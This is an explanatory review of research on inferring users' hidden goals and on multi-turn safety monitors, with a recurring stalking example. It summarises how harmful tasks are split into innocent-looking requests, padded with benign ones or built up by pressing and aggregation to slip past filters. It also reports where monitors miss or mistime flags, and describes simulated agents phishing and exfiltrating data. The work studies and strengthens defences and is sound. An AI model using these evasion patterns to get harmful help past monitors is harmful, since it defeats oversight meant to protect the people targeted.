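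Models without special training did poorly. GPT-4o found the correct boundaries for 20.1% of intentions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of them, found 68.6%. Their descriptions of the intentions scored 0.25 and 0.32 for similarity to what the participants had written, where 1 means identical in meaning. After training on Yan and colleagues' data, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B found every boundary, and its similarity score rose from 0.24 to 0.49. It may have found the boundaries by learning to split the stream whenever participants switched apps, since that was when they described their intentions. Yan and colleagues examined 100 correctly divided sequences and found that most of the low similarity scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details. These models are about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the newest ones can do.

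The result most relevant to detecting harm is from a second task, predicting what the person will do next. Given a list of the person's earlier intentions, GPT-4o chose the right category for the next one 34.5% of the time and a specially trained Qwen-2.5-7B 50.0%. With the raw actions instead, their accuracy fell to 12.0% and 8.5%, although Yan and colleagues trained Qwen separately for that version. This suggests that it helps to work out what each group of actions was for before reasoning about the whole, as a recogniser would have to do to connect the questions about photos, the gym and the tracking tag. Length may explain some of the difference, because the raw sequences ran to as many as 12,000 tokens.

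In Yan and colleagues' task, models infer unstated goals from a sequence of actions, so it comes closer than IntentGrasp to testing how they use accumulating evidence. However, the model sees the whole sequence before it answers. Because the experiment doesn't measure how the model's guess changes after each action, it can't show whether the model would have recognised the goal early enough to matter. Filters also removed harmful content from the data.

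### When the goal changes during the conversation

The calculation in the previous section assumed that a user keeps the same goal throughout, but people often change their minds, and an assistant has to notice. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied this by turning single questions into seven-message conversations. The simulated user reveals details gradually, corrects some of them and sometimes moves on to a related task. By the last message, the user always wants exactly what the original question asked for, so the original answer key still applies.

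Nearly all nine models did worse in a conversation than with a single message. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three models completed correctly in each setting.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 → 80.5 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 96.5 → 79.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 → 71.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 75.0 → 68.0 |
| Web search | 65.0 → 57.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 |
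| Fixing software | 86.0 → 80.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |

These figures measure whether the model completed the task, which involves more than knowing what the user wants. For example, GPT-5.1 dropped from 72% to zero on fixing software largely because it used up its allowance of tool calls. Tack and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.1's understanding separately on the mathematics problems. After every message, they asked it to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model marked the answer. GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time when the user had revealed new details twice, 96% when the user had corrected something twice, and 82% when the user had switched tasks twice.

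Another experiment estimated how much of the loss came from misunderstanding the user. In conversations where the user switched tasks, GPT-5.5 answered 65% of the database questions correctly, compared with 80% when it received the whole question at once. When the experimenters restated the user's full current request with every message, accuracy rose to 75%. Losing track of the request therefore seems to explain about two thirds of the drop. The rest occurred even though the model was given the correct request, which matters for the last of the five conditions, that the response changes once the model recognises the goal.

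*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of whether requests that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the answer. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns 125 tasks in coding, mathematics, databases, writing and tool use into conversations in which a simulated user makes some requests and later drops them. The researchers kept a withdrawn request only if obeying it would change the task's score. They compared these conversations with versions that stated the final request in one message.

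All eight models did worse at every level of difficulty. Gemini 3.5 Flash fully solved 63.2% of tasks from a single message and 26.4% from the hardest conversations, GPT-5.4 solved 60.8% and 22.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59.2% and 18.4%. Because the hard conversations are also long, the researchers used Qwen3.5-122B to test whether length alone explained the drop. Its average score was 0.778 from a single message, 0.469 in conversations where the user made changes, and 0.734 in equally long conversations without changes. Most of the loss therefore came from the changes.

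As in the study by Tack and colleagues, telling the model what the user wanted helped only partly. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 in conversations where the user's request changed and 0.549 when the researchers added an exact statement of the final request. This closed a little under half of the gap to its single-message score of 0.778. It seems that superseded requests can still distract a model that has been told which request is current.

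Both benchmarks spread information over many messages, but neither really tests whether a model can infer a goal from accumulating evidence. The users say what they want, and in the conversations by Tack and colleagues they also signal changes with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The model has to remember and update a stated goal, whereas the assistant in the stalking example has to infer one that the user never mentions. Of the five studies, only the one by Gusmão and colleagues keeps an unstated goal the same while varying how much evidence the model is given, but it presents each problem in a single prompt.

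Skill at following a changing request might even make a model worse at recognising a harmful goal. Suppose the user in the stalking example asks when a named person is usually at the gym and then writes, "Never mind the gym." A helpful assistant should drop the question, but a recogniser should remember it, because someone checking their own exposure was unlikely to ask it. To improve scores on IntentFlux, Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, a program that keeps a list of the user's current requests and deletes withdrawn ones along with any conclusions drawn from them. It raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A monitor given only such a list would have no record that the user had asked about the gym.

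## Do theory-of-mind tests measure the skill needed to read a user's goal?

To infer a goal that a user never mentions, an assistant has to reason about what that person knows and wants. Psychologists have tested this ability, called theory of mind, in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give similar tests to language models. The newest models score well on many of them. Researchers still dispute what the tests measure, so it is unclear whether a model with a high score could infer a user's unstated goal.

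### Sally, Anne and a bag of popcorn

The best-known theory-of-mind test is about false beliefs. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives this example. Sally puts a sandwich on a table while Anne watches, then leaves the room, and Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. The experimenter asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. Someone who answers "under the couch" and "on the table" has kept Sally's belief separate from the facts. In another version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label, and the question is what Sam thinks the bag contains.

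Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of test to 11 language models in a study first circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged unintentionally in language models or the classic tests had never measured it.

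Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. Altered stories like Ullman's were harder for people too, though the models' scores fell further. A model's failure on the transparent bag is therefore some evidence of a weakness, but not proof that it cannot reason about beliefs at all.

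Since then, the older tests have become too easy to separate the best models. High scores are also hard to trust because the classic stories and their answers are common in training data, as critics quoted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) point out. The survey also describes a newer test, built from conversations between role-playing models, on which strong models still do worse than people, particularly when someone holds a false belief.

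### What a correct answer shows

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, think the dispute has lasted because the two sides are answering different questions. One question is whether a model infers the same mental states that people do when they watch somebody act, and the other is whether it infers them by the same kind of computation. Kosinski's results bear on the first question and Ullman's altered stories on the second, so both men can be right.

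Their analogy is multiplication. A program could store a table of products and add the correct answer whenever it got one wrong. It would pass more and more tests without learning to multiply. Companies may do something similar when they update a model on published examples that it failed. Ullman's transparent bag example has been public since 2023, so a new model may get it right only because the example was in its training data.

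Hu and colleagues would prefer tests that target the computation, such as the inverse planning that Baker and colleagues proposed. In one benchmark they recommend, a model learns from agents that cross a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The benchmark then tests whether the model expects an agent to go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around the barrier. The same principle applied in Baker's mazes, where a gap in the wall changed what people inferred from the alien's detour.

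How a monitor infers a user's goal matters, even though the monitor only has to flag the right conversations. A stored table of suspicious sequences would catch users who repeat a known sequence but miss a user who hides the goal by choosing questions that are not in the table. The method therefore has to carry over to unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't have to be the one people use. Hu and colleagues mention proposals that people themselves sometimes link what they see directly to a mental state, without reasoning through a theory of how others behave.

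They also warn that models can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. A model might also fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing, or because the text's emphasis on a misleading label makes the label seem important.

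For a scientist, both kinds of error spoil the measurement. For harm detection, accidental success is worse because it hides a weakness. If a monitor misses a stalker because the conversation was confusing, the failure still counts. Hu and colleagues accept that the strictest tests may be appropriate for a system whose users could be harmed.

### Harmful intentions and harmful outcomes

Most theory-of-mind research on language models is about beliefs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers and found that most of the work used false-belief tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 46 kinds of task and 8,513 questions in Chinese and English. Each question follows a short scene and has four possible answers. The paper tested 22 models, from Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, which were among the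 strongest in late 2025. Llama 2 models averaged between 45% and 55%, and the newest models over 80%.

Seven of the tasks, with 903 questions between them, are about intentions. Several require a model to infer a goal from very little evidence:

- A swordsman swings at a bamboo stem, misses and scratches a passing cat. The model has to choose an action that would achieve what he was trying to do, which is to cut the bamboo.
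- A student buys a cheap roast chicken during an outbreak of bird flu, and the woman behind him asks whether he has heard any news lately. The model has to see that she is warning him about the chicken.
- Nick throws away James's painting because he thinks nobody wants it. Ella knows whose it is but says nothing, because she doesn't want it to be more popular than hers. The model has to say what each of them intended.

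The task closest to detecting harm, which Tong and colleagues call Harmful Intention, has 186 questions. In their example, a doctor asks Xiao Wang to add a "supplementary fluid" to a patient's infusion, and the possible answers describe different versions of what happens next. In one, the label warns of a fatal overdose and he adds the fluid anyway, but it is only saline, so his harmful intention has a harmless outcome. In another, the label says "regular supplement" but the bottle holds too much insulin, so he harms the patient without meaning to. The model has to pick the version in which the intention and the outcome differ in harmfulness, or the one in which they match.

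An assistant needs to make the same distinction. Someone who fears that a former partner has hidden a tracking tag in their bag asks a question that sounds alarming, while a stalker asks about people-search sites in a way that sounds harmless. A system that judges users by how dangerous the subject sounds would misjudge both.

Tong and colleagues list Harmful Intention among the tasks where accuracy was markedly lower than on other tasks of the same type. Pairs of trained annotators chose the same answer 93% of the time, so people found the answers fairly clear. Part of the difficulty may be working out what Xiao Wang knew, since he means harm only if he read the warning. Even GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a separate task about how characters' knowledge depends on what they have seen, compared with 96% on identifying emotions that a character was hiding.

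Low scores could also come from the difficulty of comparing four versions of a scene, since the prompt told the model to give only a letter, with no reasoning. The results may also favour GPT-5.1, which drafted most of the benchmark's questions and answers before taking the test, although people checked and corrected its drafts.

### An aim pursued over several turns

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes are static. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 525 conversations, averaging about five turns, in which one person tries to persuade another. For example, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. He tells her the flowers are rare, and when that doesn't convince her, he brings up the garden's history.

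Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about what each person wanted, believed and intended at each turn. The strongest was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the scores may understate what current models can do. Three graduate students supplied the human scores. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | People |
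|---|---|---|---|
| What does the persuader want? | 50.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| What is the persuader trying to do with this message? | 16.7 | 46.0 | 78.0 |
| Which tactic will the persuader use next? | 25.0 | 73.0 | 86.8 |
| Is the other person now willing? | 33.3 | 50.1 | 84.6 |

What the persuader, Bob, wants is a goal in the sense used here, and GPT-4o identified it almost every time. Bob made this easier by stating it in his opening message and never changing his mind. The models' mistakes about his goal came mainly at the start of the conversation, when an assistant would most need to recognise a harmful goal.

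The question about each message is closer to plan recognition. The possible answers are six ways of influencing people from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion, such as making something seem scarce or showing expertise. All eight models scored between 40% and 46%, so a model that recognizes Bob's goal may still misread how he is pursuing it. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with Cialdini's categories, much as IntentGrasp's scores depended on how each dataset's creators labeled their data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, also assigned most of the official answers, following examples from human annotators.

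Most of the models answered too often that the speaker wants to make the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits. Yu and colleagues suspect that this comes from training that rewards safe and polite replies, but they did not test the idea. The category may instead be broad enough to seem to fit many messages. If training is the cause, the same habit would make a model slow to abandon the innocent explanation of the questions about the gym and the tracking tag.

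Models also had trouble following somebody whose wishes changed, such as Alice, who starts out unwilling, wavers, and eventually agrees or at least considers the idea. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly judged her willingness at every turn in 19.4% of conversations, while people did so in 61.1%. GPT-4o's score was low because smaller errors at individual turns added up over a conversation.

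### Remembering what somebody used to believe

Understanding a user over a whole conversation also requires remembering what they seemed to think or want earlier. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) test this with DToM-Track, a set of 5,794 questions about conversations in which someone changes their mind at a planned point. In one conversation, Alex assumes that a restaurant accepts same-day bookings until the manager tells him that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models have to identify what Alex believed before, what he believes now, and when his belief changed.

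On average, the six models were right about the current belief 63.9% of the time but about the earlier one only 27.7% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. They were right about when the change happened 67.5% of the time. Every model did worse on earlier beliefs than on current ones. Llama 3.3-70B, the best overall, scored 71.3% on current beliefs and 40.9% on earlier ones. Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.1% on earlier beliefs, which is below guessing, probably because it kept choosing the new belief when that was one of the options.

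Nguyen and colleagues compare this with two effects in human memory: recency bias, in which the latest information weighs too heavily, and interference, in which new information makes old information harder to retrieve. More than half of their questions are about someone's intentions or desires, so the result applies to goals as well as beliefs. A recogniser with this weakness could lose track of the gym question as soon as the user wrote, "Never mind the gym."

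This seems to conflict with IntentFlux, in which withdrawn requests kept distorting the models' answers. But an old request can influence an answer even if the model cannot report that request correctly when asked. The old request would then distort the model's replies while doing little to help it recognise the user's goal.

DToM-Track tested none of the strongest models of 2026, and five of its six models are small or from generations released in 2024 or earlier. A language model wrote the conversations and marked changes in belief with phrases such as "Actually" and "Wait", which may have made the changes easier to notice than in real conversations. The earlier belief is also still in the transcript, so prompting the model to reread it might remove much of the gap.

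### How reading a user differs from taking the tests

The Sally and Anne test assumes that Sally wants her sandwich, and measures whether someone can work out where she believes it is from what she has seen. Goal recognition usually does the reverse, assuming that people's beliefs are roughly accurate and inferring what they want. False-belief reasoning still helps with users who are mistaken, such as a passenger who thinks a platform ticket is valid for travel. It does little to distinguish a process server from a stalker, because the two may believe all the same things. Tests of intention are more relevant, but many depend on recognising hints. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a hinting task even though its concern is safety. Someone who drops a hint wants the listener to understand it, while a user with harmful intent may be trying to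 hide it.

In all of these tests, the model reads about other people and then answers a question about them. The story's writer has already picked out the details that matter, and the question tells the model to think about somebody's mind. *CoMMET* (2026) comes a little closer to a conversation by telling a story in several parts, with questions between them, but the model is still reading about a character. A user who asks about a tracking tag does not also ask the model to work out what they want. Hu and colleagues report that Gurney and colleagues (2024) have called for models with spontaneous theory of mind, which would consider other people's mental states without being prompted. Hu and colleagues think the idea deserves further study.

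A model that considers a user's mental state may still not act on what it infers. *Position* (2024), which argues that current theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, separates literal theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to that agent. In simple games with simple partners, models could be good at either skill and poor at the other. An assistant that correctly suspects stalking but still explains how to hide a tracking tag has literal but not functional theory of mind.

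The three newer benchmarks are multiple choice, with the correct answer always among the options. A model can therefore pick stalking from a list of four even if it would never have thought of it. If the list omits hiding from a violent partner, the test can't show whether the model would have considered that goal. The format also leaves out how common each goal is, as Ramírez and Geffner's experiments did by giving every goal the same base rate.

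Some of the characters in these tests deceive each other, but the narrator never deceives the model. In one of CogToM's intention tasks, a businessman, Mr Zhao, plans to bid for some valuable land. He invites his rivals to dinner and talks at length about his recent losses, which are real, so that they will stop seeing him as a threat. The model has to choose his motive from four options, and the narrator helps by reporting that the rivals now think his bid is hopeless. The rivals know that he is bidding, but they feel sorry for him and miss his reason for telling them about his losses. An assistant whose user hides a goal is in the rivals' position, and it too may hear nothing false. Games between an inspector and a rule-breaker, which a later section covers, come closer to that position.

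### Which results to use

On all four points, the tests are easier than reading a user's goal, so a pass is weaker evidence about that skill than a failure. GPT-4o's near-perfect score on what the persuader wants is good evidence that a model can follow an aim that someone states and openly pursues, but almost no evidence that it can recognize a hidden one. High scores on false-belief stories are even weaker evidence, since the stories supply the goal and models may have seen them in training.

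The failures are more useful, provided that the test format did not cause them. The most relevant is that models in DToM-Track lost track of earlier beliefs and desires, because an assistant must remember what the user wanted before to connect the gym question to the tag question. GPT-4o's trouble following Alice through a whole conversation is further evidence of this problem. The low scores on Harmful Intention are a weaker warning, because the need to compare four scenes may explain them, but every harm detector must be able to make the distinction that the task tests. The models that failed the two conversation tests date mostly from 2024, so anyone relying on those failures would need to repeat the tests on current models. The bias towards charitable explanations deserves a separate test that gives the model the same questions from users with harmless and harmful goals, without telling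 it which users are which.

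## Can a monitor tell that a conversation is heading towards harm, and in time?

Most safety filters for language models judge each message separately, so they cannot connect the four questions in the stalking example. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the conversations that these filters miss. In such a conversation, every message scores below the filter's threshold, but the conversation as a whole breaks the rules, and a scorer that also used the earlier messages would have raised an alarm.

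Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a filter marks 10% of harmless users' messages as suspicious and 30% of stalkers' messages, which gives the likelihood ratio of three from the earlier calculation. If one mark is enough to flag a four-message conversation, the filter flags 76% of stalkers and 34% of harmless users, so a flag multiplies the odds of stalking by only about 2.2. If the filter requires three marks, it flags 8% of stalkers and 0.4% of harmless users, and a flag multiplies the odds by about 23. This is much stronger evidence, but the filter misses most stalkers because a mark discards nearly all of the message's content. A monitor that reads the messages together can also use the connections between them, such as a gym timetable and a hidden tag that concern the same person.

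### Rereading the conversation after every message

The simplest way to use the history is to reread it whenever a new request arrives. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed such a monitor in 2025. At each request, a language model separate from the assistant receives everything the user has asked so far and estimates the probability that the requests are malicious. Chen and colleagues also built a dataset, DecomposedHarm, which divides harmful tasks into sequences of harmless-looking requests. In their scoring, a flag counted as a success if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, even if it came at the first request.

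*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reran Chen's monitor prompts on the part of DecomposedHarm that involves AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop and can use tools such as email. This part has 582 harmful tasks and 583 benign ones. Each harmful task has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of the conversation, so Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's replies, its tool calls and the results of those calls.

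Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of benign conversations. Chen's simplest prompt flagged 94% of harmful conversations within that limit and had an AUC of 0.945. Some of the other prompts did worse. Those with worked examples gave the highest possible suspicion score to between 10% and 31% of benign conversations, so no threshold could meet the limit.

Pramod and colleagues also tested how much the history helps by giving nine models the same task with the whole record and with only the agent's latest message. All nine had a higher AUC with the whole record, by between 0.03 and 0.09. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding, but both studies used the same harmful requests, so it is not an independent confirmation.

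Chen and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated requests made the pattern harder to recognize. Pramod and colleagues repeated the test by inserting a benign request into about half the gaps between harmful ones. Every monitor then flagged fewer harmful conversations, by one to five percentage points, while AUC changed by at most 0.012. The effect is small, probably because a monitor that rereads the whole conversation still has every harmful request in its input.

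Rereading takes more computation as a conversation grows. If messages are about equally long, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 28 messages in total for a seven-message conversation and 2,628 for a 72-message one. The designs described below that carry a summary forward do so mainly to avoid this computation.

### When a warning counts as in time

A flag raised after an agent has emailed stolen data is of little use, since nobody can recall the data. Pramod and colleagues therefore measure whether a monitor's first flag falls inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment until the agent carries out the harmful goal.

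One of their conversations has 72 messages, numbered from 0. At message 14 the agent drafts an email that poses as a company's IT department to collect passwords. The window opens at message 25, when the agent announces that it will send the email to staff. It collects the passwords and uses them to log in, and at message 67 it commits to sending the company's financial data to the attacker. The window closes at message 68, when a tool call sends the data. A first flag at message 14 is early, one at 25 or 67 is in time, and one at 71 is late. This window is 44 messages wide, but the median width is 10.

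If *t*\* is the position of the first flag and *W* is the harm window, the monitor should maximise

P(*t*\* ∈ *W* | harmful conversation), subject to P(any flag | benign conversation) ≤ 0.1

Ordinary measures count early, timely and late flags together. The table separates them for five monitors, all using Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The last two columns give the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag falls inside the window. One uses the threshold that works best on the test conversations, and the other a threshold fixed beforehand on separate benign conversations.

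| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | In window, best threshold | In window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent of the whole sequence | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Agent's latest action, given the whole record | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Quotations selected from the record | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |
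| User's requests and tool results (Chen's simplest prompt) | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 3% |

The monitor that judges the whole sequence separates harmful conversations from benign ones best, but its first flag seldom comes in time. Judging the agent's latest action instead barely lowers AUC and more than doubles the share of timely flags. The best design makes two calls to the model. The first picks out at least five quotations that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously, and the second scores them, seeing only the quotations and the first request.

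The fixed thresholds are closer to real use, because an operator can't choose a threshold after seeing which conversations are harmful. They cut the best design's result from 50% to 38% and halve the result for judging actions. The calibration set had only 58 benign conversations, which makes any single threshold unreliable. However, Pramod and colleagues repeated the procedure with 500 random divisions of the benign conversations, and the best threshold still overstated timely flags by about 12 percentage points on average. More context improved detection but did not reliably improve timing. In those repetitions, the monitor that saw only the latest message did better on timing than the one that judged actions with the whole record, at 33% against 26%.

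### Why most misses are early flags

With thresholds fixed beforehand, no monitor raised its first flag late in more than 3% of harmful conversations. The monitor that judges the whole sequence raised its first flag before the window opened in 89% of harmful conversations, inside it in 4% and after it in 1%. It raised no flag in the other 6%.

Part of this results from which messages the monitor is allowed to flag. The window always starts at a message from the agent, but this monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request that the agent is about to carry out, one message too early to count. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best result rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for judging actions.

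The rest come mostly from preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags raised more than one message before the window, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on steps such as drafting a phishing message or profiling a private individual from public pages, which the labelling rules deliberately treat as not yet harmful. Two were correct flags on harmful steps that had been labelled too late, and one was a mistake. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the best design's score from 50% to 63%.

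A monitor that infers phishing from the draft has arguably recognised the goal at the ideal moment, before anyone receives the email. The timing score counts this as a failure because an early flag interrupts the agent before it has done anything harmful. Such flags do call for caution, since a company's security team might draft the same email to train its staff. Whether an early flag is a mistake therefore depends on the response to it. Blocking the user because of a draft would be hard to defend, but watching the next few steps more closely would not.

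The harm window also fits agents better than chat. An agent sends the email itself, so the moment of harm is in the record. In the stalking example, the assistant only answers questions, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. The window might open when the assistant helps find out when the named person is at the gym, or only when it explains whether a tag can go unnoticed. Both answers are harmless if the user is hiding from a violent former partner, so nobody could place the window without knowing the user's goal.

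### What the synthetic conversations leave uncertain

Gemma wrote every reply and tool result in this benchmark and was also the main monitor. Monitors built on other models showed the same overall pattern, but they all read conversations written by Gemma.

Gemma's prompt also included the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's side, so that it would interpret ambiguous requests correctly. The agent therefore sometimes acted on the goal before the user's requests had revealed it. To check whether this gave the monitors an unfair clue, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful conversations without giving Gemma the goal. The monitor that judges the whole sequence flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, and most of its first flags were on the user's messages, which had not changed. This suggests that the clue made little difference to that monitor. They did not run this test on the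 monitor that reads only the agent's latest message, which would be most exposed to such a clue.

The start of each window is uncertain too, because a language model chose it. When a model from a different company labelled 40 of the conversations, it chose the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful at all. The timing results exclude 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, in which the main labeller found no concretely harmful action.

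Pramod and colleagues also acknowledge that good results on a fixed set of conversations don't show that a monitor is robust to someone deliberately trying to avoid it. The requests in DecomposedHarm look harmless one at a time, but their author never saw this monitor's replies and so could not adjust to them.

### A memory that updates with each message

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, avoid rereading by giving the monitor a memory of fixed size. A small language model turns each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with extra weight on words that matter for safety. A recurrent network then combines the embedding with a hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers that stands for the conversation so far. The update is

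h(*t*) = (1 − z) · h(*t* − 1) + z · h̃(*t*)

Here h(*t* − 1) is the old state, h̃(*t*) is a proposed new state based on the latest message, and z is a set of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each message. Where z is near 0, the network keeps the old state, and where z is near 1, it switches to the proposed one. A classifier then estimates the probability of harm from the hidden state and the latest embedding, so one blatant message can trigger a flag by itself.

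Each update takes about 19 milliseconds however long the conversation is. The trade-off is that the network can't reread earlier messages. If it wasn't trained to recognise that a question about somebody's gym timetable might matter later, its state may hold no information about the question by the time the tracking tag comes up. A monitor that rereads the conversation can reinterpret the gym question after seeing the mention of the tag.

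Highflame makes DeepContext, and its own employees ran the tests. They trained it on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 attacks spread over several messages and 800 benign conversations. DeepContext flagged 83% of the attacks, and 86% of the conversations it flagged were attacks, for an F1 score of 0.84. The next best systems, Llama-Prompt-Guard-2 and Granite-Guardian-3.3, both scored 0.67.

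These figures imply about 28 false alarms among the 800 benign conversations, or 3.5%. About a fifth of the test conversations were attacks. If one in 10,000 conversations were an attack, about 0.2% of the flagged conversations would be attacks, which is why Pramod and colleagues chose not to use F1.

Two features of the test make it hard to say what the memory contributed. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the benign conversations four, so longer conversations were more likely to be attacks. Longer conversations also gave every system more chances to raise a flag. The attacks and the benign conversations also came from different collections, with different subjects and styles. Albrethsen and colleagues compared DeepContext with other systems, but isolating the effect of memory would require comparing it with a copy of itself that lacked the hidden state.

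Albrethsen and colleagues compared how four language models performed with the whole conversation and with only the last five turns. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the whole conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns, and GPT-5-nano scored 0.58 and 0.65. The other two models showed little or no difference. Albrethsen and colleagues conclude that a long harmless opening dilutes the signs of an attack. This may still be consistent with the finding by Pramod and colleagues that history helps, because five turns cover most of a typical attack in this test, so the shorter version still contained plenty of history. Together, the two results suggest that a monitor needs more than the latest message, but that adding the whole conversation does not always help further.

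DeepContext raised its first flag after 4.2 turns on average. Without a label for when harm began, we can't tell whether the flag came in time.

### Three running signals

Mishra and colleagues track quantities that a person can inspect. They calculate three signals after every turn:

- **Semantic drift** is the distance in meaning between the user's original aim and the current state of the conversation. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it is zero when they match.
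- **Information accumulation** measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person or organisation. For a person, the details include employer, location, schedule and contact information, and more sensitive details count for more. The share of the profile that is complete is then squared, so half a profile counts as a quarter and the last few details add the most.
- **The compliance gradient** is the rate at which the assistant's refusals have declined over roughly the last six turns.

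Their default risk score rescales the drift and the gradient and takes a weighted sum:

risk = 0.35 · drift + 0.45 · accumulation + 0.20 · gradient

In the stalking example, the score would probably stay low. The conversation drifts only a little, from people-search sites to tracking tags. Accumulation rises only if the assistant supplies details about the named person, because the system extracts them from the assistant's replies. An assistant that answers all four questions never refuses, so the gradient stays flat.

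Mishra and colleagues tested the score, and a small neural network called CRA-Net that learns to combine the signals, on conversations they generated themselves. Each conversation has eight user messages, and each harmful one has a benign twin on a similar topic. The conversations are of three types. In fragmentation, the user divides prohibited instructions into harmless parts, as in decomposition. In conditioning, the user presses and reframes the request until the assistant gives way. In aggregation, the user collects innocuous facts about a person until together they become sensitive. The table gives the AUC for each type on the 240 test conversations, except in the third row. There, the network was trained without the type being tested, and the test covers all 400 conversations of that type.

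| Monitor | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| CRA-Net, trained on all three types | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CRA-Net, trained on the other two types | 0.447 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Aggregation is the type most like stalking, and the weighted sum gives its harmful conversations lower scores than their matched benign ones. The benign conversations ask about famous historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the answers are full of names and places. The harmful ones concern invented private individuals, about whom there is less to extract. The signal that counts disclosed details is therefore higher for the benign conversations.

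CRA-Net corrects this only for types of attack it has seen. Its AUC of zero on aggregation means that every harmful conversation scored below every benign one. When Mishra and colleagues had a language model reword the templates behind the conversations, CRA-Net's overall AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, so it had partly learned particular phrases. With five types of attack instead of three, training on four and testing on the fifth gave an average AUC of 0.628, and fragmentation and aggregation were still below chance.

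Another version of CRA-Net learns to disregard the type of attack. Its AUC was 0.919 on both the original and the reworded conversations, but its results on unseen types of attack were hardly better. The published figures for its threshold can't all be right, because it reportedly caught 90% of the harmful test conversations at a threshold of 0.476 and all of them at 0.492, and raising a threshold can never catch more.

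The compliance signal relies on keywords to detect refusals. When Mishra and colleagues compared its labels with those of Llama Guard 3, a safety model, on 200 turns, the two agreed only 11.5% of the time.

Their most useful result is that a difference in conversation length can make a detector look much more accurate than it is. The existing CoSafe collection contains 750 gradual attacks with three user messages each and 1,050 other conversations with one. Counting the messages separates the two groups perfectly, and the weighted score had an AUC of 0.9999. When the same attacks were compared with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user messages, the AUC fell to 0.083, because the ordinary chats changed subject more than the attacks did and so showed more drift. The difference in length between DeepContext's attacks and its benign conversations is therefore a serious concern.

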